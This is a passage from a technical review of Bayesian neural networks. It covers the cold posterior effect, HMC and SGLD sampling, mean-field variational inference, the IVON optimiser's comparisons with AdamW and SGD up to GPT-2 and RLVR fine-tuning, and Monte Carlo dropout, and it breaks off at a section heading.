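Defining a posterior requires a likelihood, which is a proper probability for the labels given the weights. This likelihood should have a separate factor for each image. Batch normalisation, a routine training practice, violates this requirement because it rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance across the batch, so the probability of one image's label depends on the other images. Izmailov and colleagues replaced it with filter response normalisation, which treats every image independently.

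Data augmentation, which trains on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image, is harder to replace. Suppose a network gives (cat, dog) probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for one crop of a photograph and (0.5, 0.5) for another. Ordinary training averages the logarithms, which amounts to giving "cat" a probability of √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 and "dog" √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22, for a total of 0.89. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, point out that a valid likelihood must have the same total for every input, but this total varies between images. This doesn't matter in ordinary training, which only needs a loss that leads to good weights.

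HMC's largest requirement is compute. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 of each, which left 720 networks. This took more than 60 million epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 500 for ordinary training. Each sample took about an hour on 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips). They presented HMC as a tool for studying the posterior and called it impractical for most realistic uses.

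### Cold posteriors

The temperature T in the sampler changes the distribution that it draws from. The tempered posterior is

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

Values of the temperature T below 1 give a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated than the posterior given by Bayes' rule. This temperature is different from the one used in temperature scaling.

A coin-toss example illustrates the effect of cooling. Let θ be the coin's chance of heads, with a flat prior, and suppose 10 tosses gave 8 heads. At T = 1 the posterior is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)², which is Beta(9, 3), with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12. At T = 0.1 it is proportional to θ⁸⁰(1 − θ)²⁰, which is Beta(81, 21), with mean 0.79 and standard deviation 0.04. This is the same posterior that 80 heads in 100 tosses would give at T = 1, as if each toss had been counted ten times.

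Raising a flat prior to a power leaves it flat, but raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T narrows it by multiplying its variance by T. As T approaches zero, the posterior shrinks to the weights with the lowest total loss, which are the weights that ordinary training is meant to find. Cooling therefore makes a Bayesian network more like an ordinary one.

### The evidence for a cost

Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation and batch normalisation. They ran the sampler for 1,500 epochs, discarded the first 150, and then saved one network at the end of each 50-epoch cycle, which gave 27 networks. The baseline was a single network trained by SGD for 200 epochs with separately tuned settings.

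At T = 1, the average of the 27 networks had an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.22% for the single network. The 27 networks used 7.5 times as many training epochs and 27 times as much computation per prediction, so a lack of compute can't explain their lower accuracy. Accuracy and NLL both improved markedly once T fell below about 0.1, and at T = 0.0001 the average of the sampled networks beat the single network.

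The text classifier was a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, trained to sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. Its accuracy at T = 1 was 81.95%, and the best results came at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. The SGD baseline overfitted after about ten epochs, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test result from any epoch. This gave the baseline a small advantage, because a real user could not have known in advance which epoch to pick.

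They then looked for a fault in the sampler. Langevin theory predicts how large the momenta should be at a given temperature, and the observed values matched. Changing the batch size did not move the best temperature to 1. Extrapolating to an infinite number of samples improved the T = 1 result, but not enough to match the results at lower temperatures. On artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, both this sampler and HMC did best at T = 1. However, that last check used networks with only ten units per layer and 100 data points, so a sampler that passes it could still work poorly on a ResNet.

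The effect had also appeared in earlier work. Wenzel and colleagues listed eight papers that had used a cold posterior or its variational counterpart, two of them by accident. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

### The reply from near-exact sampling

Izmailov and colleagues tested all methods on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions: a ResNet-20 with filter response normalisation, no augmentation, and 40,960 of the 50,000 training images. In the table, SGLD is a sampler that needs little compute, like the one Wenzel and colleagues used but without momentum. The last column gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the test images at five strengths.

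| Method | Training epochs | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 500 | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| SGLD, T = 1 | 10,000 per chain | 89.32% | 78.80% |
| HMC, T = 1 | over 60 million for three chains | 89.64% | 70.91% |

On clean images, HMC was 6.2 points more accurate than ordinary training and 1.2 points more accurate than the ensemble, contrary to the claim that estimating uncertainty reduces accuracy. It also had the best NLL, and it was best on both measures on CIFAR-100 and IMDB. Its calibration was similar to that of the other methods, except ordinary training, which had the worst ECE.

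No test can prove that a chain has converged. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. By the usual standard, the chains agreed for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Some weights still differed a good deal between chains, so "near-exact" describes the predictions better than it describes the weights.

Later results weakened the IMDB half of the original evidence. When Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, although colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' released code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with about 82% in the original paper.

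The CIFAR-10 result did replicate, but only with augmentation. This comparison used the original sampler rather than HMC, and a single chain for each setting:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch | no | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response | no | 84.27% | 80.84% |

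Cooling the posterior raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it by two or three without. The table also shows that, with batch normalisation, augmentation raised accuracy by only half a point for the T = 1 posterior, compared with six points for the cold posterior.

Wenzel and colleagues had also tried removing both augmentation and batch normalisation. They measured 87.1% accuracy at T = 1 and 87.8% at T ≈ 0.02, with almost identical NLL, and called the experiment slightly inconclusive. The two groups disagree about whether cooling still helps a little in that setup, but the large gain disappeared in both groups' experiments.

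### Corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

HMC fell from first place to last on corrupted images, level with a single ordinary network and eight points behind SGLD. This was surprising because people often recommend Bayesian networks for exactly this situation.

Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the problem on handwritten digits with a small network. At one level of added noise, an ordinarily trained network classified almost 60% of images correctly, while a single HMC sample classified only about 20% correctly. They argue that a posterior sample fits the training data less closely than an optimised network does, and that averaging samples more than makes up for this on clean images but cannot do so under heavy noise. HMC at T = 0.001 closed the gap on the digits. They suspected that the same would happen on CIFAR-10-C, but did not test it. They also suggested that the robustness reported in earlier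 work for Bayesian methods that need less compute may be a sign that those methods approximate the posterior poorly.

Detection of OOD inputs went better. When inputs were scored by one minus the largest averaged probability, HMC reached an AUROC of 0.857 with CIFAR-100 images as the OOD inputs and 0.881 with images of house numbers. The ensemble reached 0.853 on both, and the Mahalanobis score reached 0.882 and 0.991. The 0.991 matches what Lee and colleagues had published for their own network, so the Mahalanobis figures were probably taken from that work, in which case the comparison is not between detectors on the same network. Even so, the results give no sign that near-exact sampling beats a good detector applied to an already trained network.

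### Why cooling helps

If the prior and the likelihood are right and the sampling is exact, T = 1 is the best temperature on average. A cold posterior effect therefore means that at least one of these three conditions does not hold.

Data augmentation is the best-supported explanation for why cooling the posterior helps on CIFAR-10. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) argues that augmentation softens the likelihood. Averaging the log-probability over K copies of an image makes each copy count as 1/K of an observation, but the network still has to fit all of them. The posterior then fits the training images too loosely, and cooling restores the lost weight of the evidence. Nabarro and colleagues reject the more intuitive account, that extra copies are extra data and should make the posterior more concentrated, because the copies' labels are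 not independent. A person labelled each photograph once, and training reused that label for every copy.

Nabarro and colleagues tested whether an invalid likelihood was causing the problem. They averaged the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.7 and 0.3 in the two-crop example, so the total is one. They could compute this likelihood exactly by using a fixed set of eight alterations. Cooling still helped in every augmented setup except one, which predicted much worse than the rest. They concluded that the invalid likelihood cannot be the whole explanation.

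They went further and tentatively reversed the argument of Izmailov and colleagues, suggesting that the *absence* of the effect without augmentation is the artefact. They reasoned that T = 1 is only guaranteed to be best for the right model, and that models with augmentation predict better, so those models are presumably closer to right. The first step is sound, but the second is weaker, because a model can be right about shifted and mirrored images and still be wrong about something else, such as how noisy the labels are.

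Another explanation is based on label noise. Adlam and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors greatly overestimate the aleatoric uncertainty in datasets like CIFAR, whose labels are very clean. A network that gives every training label a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 per image, which is a fairly light penalty under a standard posterior. Cooling to T = 0.1 increases the penalty to 2.2. Cooling is then an indirect way to encode the belief that the labels are reliable. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* encodes that belief directly, through a model with an explicit setting for label noise. The model was competitive on image classification without tempering, which is good evidence that beliefs about label noise matter.

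The labels are clean partly because of curation. If three annotators each choose "cat" independently with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. A dataset that keeps only unanimous images has in effect three labels for each, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/3 on the likelihood. The leftover probability goes to the outcome in which the annotators disagree and the image is discarded. Wenzel and colleagues had noticed that a cold likelihood makes sense if the leftover probability goes to an extra outcome, but they dismissed the idea because they thought the extra outcome could never occur.

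The direct evidence for curation is mixed. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) produced a cold posterior effect by curating data artificially, but found none in a real curated dataset. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the future reward of each action in a game. Lower temperatures were associated with better play, which curation can't explain because no human had labelled the data.

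Wenzel and colleagues mainly suspected the prior of causing the cold posterior effect. They drew random ResNets from their Gaussian prior and found that a typical draw assigned nearly all of CIFAR-10 to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing any data. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. Izmailov and colleagues found that three different priors on IMDB gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Nabarro and colleagues cite an experiment in which a prior better suited to image networks improved performance but made the cold posterior effect larger. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that among approximations that need less computation, the choice of method mattered much more than the choice among four simple priors.

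These results don't fully rule out the prior as a cause, since most of the comparisons used fairly simple distributions over individual weights. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* found that a bad prior, augmentation or artificial curation can each produce the effect on its own. It suggests that the effect is unlikely to have a single cause or a simple fix.

A 2024 thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, gives a more general explanation. It proves that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting, meaning that where cooling improves predictions, the T = 1 posterior fits the data less well than it could. Underfitting is better understood as something the other causes share than as an alternative to them, since a softened likelihood, an exaggerated belief in label noise and a prior that favours odd functions can all keep the posterior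 from fitting the training data closely. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reviews the literature and similarly traces the various causes to underfitting or overestimated aleatoric uncertainty.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

In both sets of experiments, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates rose and fell together on clean test data, much as the theory of proper scoring rules would suggest. The T = 1 posterior of Wenzel and colleagues lost accuracy, and its Brier score and ECE were also worse than those of the cold posteriors. HMC improved on ordinary training in accuracy, NLL and ECE. The networks and datasets were small, but an inherent trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty estimation should have appeared in them as well.

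A developer could still lose accuracy by switching to exact Bayesian inference. The ordinary network that HMC beat reached only 83.44% accuracy because it was trained without augmentation. The ordinary ResNet-20 of Wenzel and colleagues, trained with augmentation, batch normalisation and all 50,000 images, reached 92.22%, which is 2.6 points more than HMC. The comparison is rough because the setups differ in several ways, but it suggests that the loss comes from giving up a good training recipe to obtain a valid likelihood, and that averaging over the posterior does not itself reduce accuracy. A cold posterior lets the developer keep the recipe, but it adds a setting to tune, and the resulting distribution no longer follows from the stated prior and likelihood.

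Sampling the posterior more exactly also improved accuracy very little. SGLD, which used 20 times as many epochs per chain as ordinary training, came within 0.3 points of HMC on clean images and did far better than HMC on corrupted ones. The ensemble, which is not designed to follow the posterior, also achieved most of HMC's gain over a single network. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from averaging networks that disagree, which can be done with a tiny fraction of HMC's compute.

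## Variational training, from small image networks to GPT-2

Variational inference avoids the enormous compute of HMC by replacing sampling with optimisation. The user picks a family of simple distributions over the weights, and training searches that family for the member closest to the posterior. Much of the belief that accuracy conflicts with uncertainty estimation comes from the method's poor early results.

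### One mean and one variance per weight

Variational training looks for the distribution q that minimises

F(q) = λ E_q[ℓ̄(w)] + KL(q ‖ p)

Here ℓ̄(w) is the average loss over the training examples, E_q is an average over weights drawn from q, and p is the prior. The first term is small when typical draws from q fit the data, and the KL divergence grows as q moves away from the prior. If ℓ̄ is the average NLL and λ is the number of training examples, the best q in the family is the one with the smallest KL divergence to the true posterior. A larger λ gives the data more weight and acts like a lower temperature.

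The most common family is the mean-field Gaussian. Each weight has its own mean m and standard deviation σ, and the weights are independent. This avoids the enormous covariance matrix that a full Gaussian would need.

A single weight shows how the objective sets σ. Suppose that near m the average loss has curvature h, so that a random shift of size σ raises it by about ½hσ². With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/s, the terms that contain σ are ½λhσ² + ½sσ² − log σ. They are smallest at

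σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ)), with δ = s/λ

As in the Laplace approximation, the variance is small where the loss curves steeply.

Bayes by Backprop, a method from 2015, finds m and σ by ordinary gradient descent. At each step it draws a standard normal number ε for every weight, sets w = m + σε, and computes the gradient at w. Learning both m and σ for each weight doubles the number of adjustable values. σ is also hard to learn, because the gradient of the data term with respect to σ is the ordinary gradient times ε, which can change sign from one draw to the next. Many steps must be averaged to separate the useful part of this gradient from the noise. Shen and colleagues list such noisy gradients among the reasons for the poor early results.

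A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 91.1% accuracy with Bayes by Backprop and 91.9% with SGD. The variational network was also worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.053, compared with 0.040 for SGD.

### Too much uncertainty where the data lie

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that mean-field inference is overconfident about a model's weights but often not about its predictions. Textbooks usually describe it simply as overconfident. The paper studies linear regression, where the approximation can be compared with the exact answer.

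Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1. Suppose all nine training examples have the input (1, 1). The precision matrix of the posterior, which is the inverse of its covariance, is then

[[10, 9], [9, 10]]

Inverting the precision matrix gives the exact covariance, (1/19) × [[10, −9], [−9, 10]]. The mean-field solution sets the covariance between the weights to zero and gives each weight a variance of 1/10, the reciprocal of its diagonal entry in the precision matrix. With either covariance matrix Σ, the variance of a prediction at input x is xᵀΣx.

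| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.105 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The data determine the sum of the two weights quite well but contain no information about their difference. The weights are therefore negatively correlated in the exact posterior. If one is too high, the other is probably too low, and the errors cancel at (1, 1). Mean-field inference treats the errors as independent, so its variance there is nearly twice the correct value. At (1, −1) the errors add up, and its variance is a tenth of the correct value.

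The two ratios in the last column average exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues prove this for any number of weights, if the ratio is taken along each principal direction of the exact posterior. So if the mean-field approximation underestimates the variance in many directions, it must overestimate it in others. They also prove that if every weight has the same prior variance, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact one.

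The problem can get much worse with more weights. Suppose the model has 1,024 weights and the nine training examples share an input of length one, spread equally over all the weights. The exact variance at that input falls from 1 under the prior to 0.1, but the mean-field variance falls only to 0.99 because each weight alone contributes very little to the prediction. In an experiment of this kind with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues found that the mean-field prediction was nearly indistinguishable from the prior.

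This suggests another possible cause of the cold posterior effect that requires no fault in the prior, the likelihood or the data. In this model, cooling multiplies the mean-field variances by T and leaves the means unchanged. In the two-weight example, T = 0.53 gives the right variance at (1, 1), but (1, −1) would need T = 10. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in regressions on real datasets. Temperatures below 1 brought the predictions closest to the exact ones on familiar inputs, while unfamiliar inputs needed higher temperatures, often above 1. Cooling a mean-field posterior to improve its test score may therefore worsen its overconfidence on OOD inputs.

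In linear regression, none of this affects the predicted values, since the mean-field means are exactly right. In a deep classifier, however, excess noise can shift the means, because training measures the loss at noisy weights, and averaging over the noise can change the predicted class. The evidence that deep networks behave like the linear model is still preliminary. Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks on a sine curve and found that the one with 512 units per layer was much less certain than the one with 16, even in regions with training data.

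### The IVON optimiser, line by line

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) minimises the same mean-field objective as Bayes by Backprop, but it computes σ from a running estimate of the curvature h, using the formula above, instead of training σ as a second set of values. IVON needs about as much memory as Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training builds on, because Adam stores a comparable number for every weight, a running average of squared gradients.

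Before training, the user sets m to the usual random starting weights, h to a constant h₀, the average gradient g to zero and λ to the number of training examples. Each step then does the following for every weight:

1. Draw w from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, and compute the gradient ĝ of the loss on a batch of examples at w.
2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ (w − m)/σ².
3. Update the average gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
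4. Update the average curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Correct g for having started at zero: ḡ = g/(1 − β₁ᵗ), where t is the number of steps so far.
6. Move the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate.
7. Recompute the noise: σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The second step estimates the curvature from a gradient that training already computes. Suppose the loss has slope 1 and curvature 4 at m, and σ is 0.1. A draw 0.1 above m has gradient 1.4, which gives the estimate ĥ = 1.4 × 0.1/0.01 = 14. A draw 0.1 below m has gradient 0.6, which gives ĥ = 0.6 × (−0.1)/0.01 = −6. The average is 4, the correct curvature, but each estimate is very noisy and some are negative.

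This is why β₂ has to be close to one. At 0.99999, a common setting, h averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps. The last term in the fourth step keeps h + δ from becoming negative, which would break the next two steps. With a = h + δ and d = (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h), the updated value of h + δ is a + d + d²/(2a). This equals ((a + d)² + a²)/(2a), which is positive whenever a is.

VOGN, an earlier method of this type, estimated curvature by squaring each example's gradient separately. It took 0.68 hours to train a ResNet-20, while IVON, SGD and AdamW (a widely used variant of Adam) each took 0.38 hours.

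IVON is more sensitive to its starting value h₀ than the simple recipe suggests. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues got 92.7% accuracy with h₀ = 0.5 but 9.9% with h₀ = 0.001, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. With 50,000 training examples and their value of δ, the formula for σ gives initial noise of about 0.006 per weight at h₀ = 0.5 and about 0.13 at h₀ = 0.001, which is probably too much for the network to learn. Any value from 0.1 to 5 gave at least 92.2%, so the safe range is wide.

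### IVON against AdamW and SGD

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on about 49 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, where lower is better. IVON reached lower perplexity than AdamW at all three sizes, with 12.6 against 13.0 at 773 million parameters, 14.1 against 14.5 at 355 million, and 17.9 against 18.1 at 125 million.

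They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 200 epochs. A network trained with IVON can predict in a single pass with the means m, or by averaging its predictions over 64 sets of weights drawn from q.

| Method | Passes per prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 1 | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, means only | 1 | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
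| IVON, averaged | 64 | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

Variational training improved accuracy here, along with both uncertainty measures. The two IVON rows show that almost all of the accuracy gain was already there with a single pass, so it came from training with noisy weights rather than from averaging over uncertainty. Shen and colleagues suggest that the noise steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Other optimisers target such regions without estimating uncertainty.

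Most of the improvement in ECE over SGD, however, required the 64 passes. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, IVON's mean weights alone gave an ECE of 0.152, worse than SGD's 0.113, and averaging over the passes reduced it to 0.021. Getting IVON's calibration therefore usually requires sampling at prediction time. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which might have corrected much of SGD's miscalibration with a single pass.

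Averaging predictions over sampled weights does not always help. On film reviews, a small recurrent network was 89.6% accurate with the mean weights and 87.7% accurate with averaged predictions, though the latter figure varied by about a percentage point between runs. With GPT-2, averaging improved perplexity only when it used more than eight samples.

Out-of-distribution detection improved modestly. With house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.892 when trained with IVON, 0.870 with Bayes by Backprop, and 0.867 with SGD.

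### How much depends on the baseline

The headline result on ImageNet, a gain of 2.3 points, uses AdamW as the baseline. Against SGD, the gain is 0.8 points, and SGD's own accuracy varied by about 0.45 between runs. The choice matters even more on smaller datasets, as these results from Shen and colleagues show:

| Dataset and network | AdamW | SGD | IVON, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
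| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.4% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64.1% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 47.3% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | 46.6% | 51.1% | 50.9% |

Across the 13 combinations of dataset and network that Shen and colleagues tested, IVON's lead over AdamW ranged from 1.1 to 15.4 points, and its lead over SGD ranged from −0.2 to 2.9. They attribute AdamW's poor results on the smaller datasets to overfitting. They also left one of AdamW's settings at its default and noted that a larger value might have brought it closer to SGD. They tuned every method for one network on CIFAR-10, then kept nearly all the settings for the other small-image experiments. The 15-point lead therefore reflects AdamW's poor performance more than any benefit of variational training. The comparison with SGD is the relevant test of the accuracy claim, and it still slightly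 favours IVON.

Training length also matters. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same optimiser settings but for 90 epochs instead of 200. SGD, AdamW and IVON reached similar accuracy. The two teams overlap, so the second had no obvious reason to understate IVON's performance. In a separate 100-epoch experiment, Shen and colleagues had measured 75% for IVON and 74.7% for AdamW, although with a value of h₀ chosen for a different purpose. They observed that IVON seems to benefit more than SGD from longer training, which would fit its slow estimate of the curvature. Developers may therefore need the longer run to get IVON's advantage on ImageNet.

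A modern training recipe is a stronger alternative to IVON than SGD in its usual form. Krumpl and colleagues' collection of ResNet-50 networks included one trained with such a recipe that reached 80.9% on ImageNet, 3.4 points above IVON. IVON might gain from the same recipe, but these experiments don't show whether it would. Shen and colleagues also found that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, so they replaced batch normalisation in their ImageNet network. This constrains the architecture, although the replacement did no visible harm there.

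When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained text model, on eight language tasks, IVON averaged 91.1, higher than the 90.7 from their own AdamW runs. It was lower than the 91.4 average of the AdamW results published by DeBERTa's developers, which Shen and colleagues could not reproduce.

The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because AdamW was a standard choice for language models and its settings came from earlier work. Daheim and colleagues repeated the 125-million-parameter run and got 18.0 for IVON and 18.4 for AdamW, so IVON again did better. But IVON's settings came from a search on a smaller model, which may have helped it. IVON also took longer to train, at 18.5 hours against 15.0 for the 125-million-parameter model and 44.7 against 37.5 for the 355-million one. Shen and colleagues suspect that unoptimised code is partly responsible. Until the code improves, a fair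 test would let AdamW run for about 20% longer, which could close some of the gap. IVON would also need to be compared with newer optimisers designed for efficient pretraining, such as the one in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026).

### A less favourable comparison

Variational training came last in a comparison by Cheng and colleagues. They tested Bayes by Backprop, IVON, the Laplace approximation and four particle methods with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. A particle method trains several networks at once and pushes their weights or outputs apart so they don't all reach the same solution. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the last with a ResNet-18. They used no data augmentation and ran each configuration three times.

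Bayes by Backprop and IVON had the weakest results on all three datasets, even at their best temperatures. The particle methods often matched or beat a single network trained with SGD. Both variational methods showed a strong cold posterior effect. Augmentation can't explain the effect here, so the result fits Odgers and colleagues' account that the mean-field approximation itself makes predictions too uncertain.

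The earlier study by Shen and colleagues also found that several networks together predict better than one. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, five networks trained with SGD reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for a single IVON run and 94.4% for five IVON runs together. The two studies disagree on whether one variational network predicts worse than one ordinary network.

Scale can't fully explain the difference in results. Cheng and colleagues tested nothing as large as ImageNet or GPT-2, but Shen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where IVON slightly outperformed SGD.

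Augmentation is another difference. Shen and colleagues presumably used it, because their ResNet-20 trained with SGD reached 91.9%, close to the 92.2% that Wenzel and colleagues got with augmentation and far above the 83.4% that Izmailov and colleagues got without it. But it's hard to see why removing augmentation would hurt IVON more than SGD. Noise in the weights curbs overfitting, which should help more when the training images never vary. Izmailov and colleagues also found that Bayesian averaging compared well with SGD when there was no augmentation.

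Tuning is a more plausible explanation. For each combination of dataset, prior and temperature, Cheng and colleagues tried 12 settings for IVON, combining two learning rates, three schedules for halving the learning rate and two batch sizes. They did not vary h₀, although changing it alone had moved accuracy from 10% to 93% in Shen and colleagues' experiments. They also did not try the learning rate of 0.2 or the smooth decay schedule that Shen and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. If the ResNet-18 kept its usual batch normalisation, that would have been a further handicap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their budget was limited and that the results may not show any method at its best, but they argue that many users can't run an exhaustive search either. This is a fair point about practice, but needing expert tuning is a different drawback from an inherent loss of accuracy.

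They also chose the settings with the best validation accuracy, which could explain poor calibration or NLL but not poor accuracy.

Near T = 0, a variational network has almost no noise left in its weights, so an exaggerated posterior variance can hardly explain poor performance there. If the network still trails at its best temperature, the optimisation is the more likely cause. IVON is especially vulnerable at low temperatures because its curvature estimate divides by σ². In the earlier example, with slope 1 and σ = 0.1, the noise in ĥ was ±10. With σ = 0.01, it would be ±100. Extreme cooling might therefore damage IVON's training instead of turning it into SGD.

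A team with no stake in IVON could settle most of this with a fairly small experiment, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, and with both kinds of normalisation. SGD, AdamW and IVON would get the same number of tuning trials and the same training time, and IVON's trials would include h₀ and λ. If IVON matched SGD only after h₀ was in its safe range, tuning would explain the disagreement. If it still lost without augmentation but not with it, the favourable results would depend on the training recipe. If it lost everywhere, the results of Shen and colleagues would probably reflect their skill with their own method. There is some outside evidence of what that skill can achieve, since an earlier version of IVON won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods on how closely their predictions matched those of a posterior sampled on hundreds of TPUs. But a method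 can match that posterior closely without being more accurate than SGD.

### Larger models since 2024

Researchers have since applied variational training to much larger networks, but mostly to fine-tune networks already trained in the ordinary way. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies IVON to small add-on matrices in a language model, and *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related variational method to a model with 32 billion parameters. For models that answer questions about images, *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) found that training with IVON took 0.8% to 4.2% longer than with AdamW, far less than the overhead on GPT-2.

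Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used IVON to train all the weights of two seven-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model generates 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. The noise in the weights was meant to improve training by making the attempts more varied, rather than to improve uncertainty estimates.

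| Training | Olmo-3, average score | Qwen2.5-Math, average score |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.0 | 45.4 |
| IVON, one draw of the weights per step | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| IVON, attempts split over four draws | 44.0 | 46.9 |

Replacing AdamW with IVON made little difference. One model scored slightly worse and the other slightly better, with standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.4. Splitting the attempts over four draws gave the best average for both models, but took about 1.5 times as long. It was also sensitive to the noise level. For Olmo-3, λ = 10⁹ gave the score in the table, but with λ = 10⁸, about three times as much noise, training collapsed and the score fell to zero.

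The experiment also raises doubt about how much the variances reflect the data. Before the reinforcement learning, Venkatkrishna and colleagues had fine-tuned Olmo-3 with IVON on worked solutions. By the end, fewer than 8% of the curvature values h had moved more than 10% from their starting constant, h₀. IVON had therefore given almost every weight about the same noise, so the posterior mostly reflected the user's choice of h₀ and λ. They think the fine-tuning may have been too short. The learned differences did seem to matter during the reinforcement learning, since fixed noise of the same overall size gave worse results than AdamW.

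## Dropout sampling and ensembles of networks

Variational training has to learn how much noise each weight should have. Two more popular methods skip that step. Monte Carlo dropout reuses a kind of noise that many networks are already trained with, and a deep ensemble compares the predictions of several ordinary networks.

### Monte Carlo dropout

At every training step, dropout sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability φ, the dropout rate, and divides the remaining units by 1 − φ to keep the layer's average output the same. Monte Carlo dropout, proposed by Gal and Ghahramani in 2016, also does this at prediction time. The average of the outputs over many passes is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) describes this as drawing weights from an approximate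 posterior, since switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its weights to zero.

A single output shows what the spread measures. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions cᵢ from the units before it. With dropout on those units, its variance is

φ/(1 − φ) · Σᵢ cᵢ²

Four contributions of 1 add up to 4, and so do contributions of 5, −3, 4 and −2. At φ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.67 for the first set and 2.45 for the second. The uncertainty estimate is therefore larger when the output depends on big contributions that cancel. But the user chooses φ, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the factor φ/(1 − φ), and therefore the variance, by 2.25 if the contributions stay the same.

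People usually say that the method needs a network trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues show that this isn't strictly true, at least for regression, because a user can add dropout layers to a finished network. The difficulty is that a network trained without dropout copes badly with missing units. Its error rises quickly with φ, and the small rates that keep the error low produce far too little variance. Their remedy is to multiply every variance by

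C = (1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)²/σ̂ₙ²

where yₙ is the true value for validation example n, ŷₙ is the prediction and σ̂ₙ² is the dropout variance. If squared errors are nine times the variances on average, C is 9 and every standard deviation triples. After this correction, the added dropout was competitive with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout on eight small regression datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks.

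### What dropout costs during training

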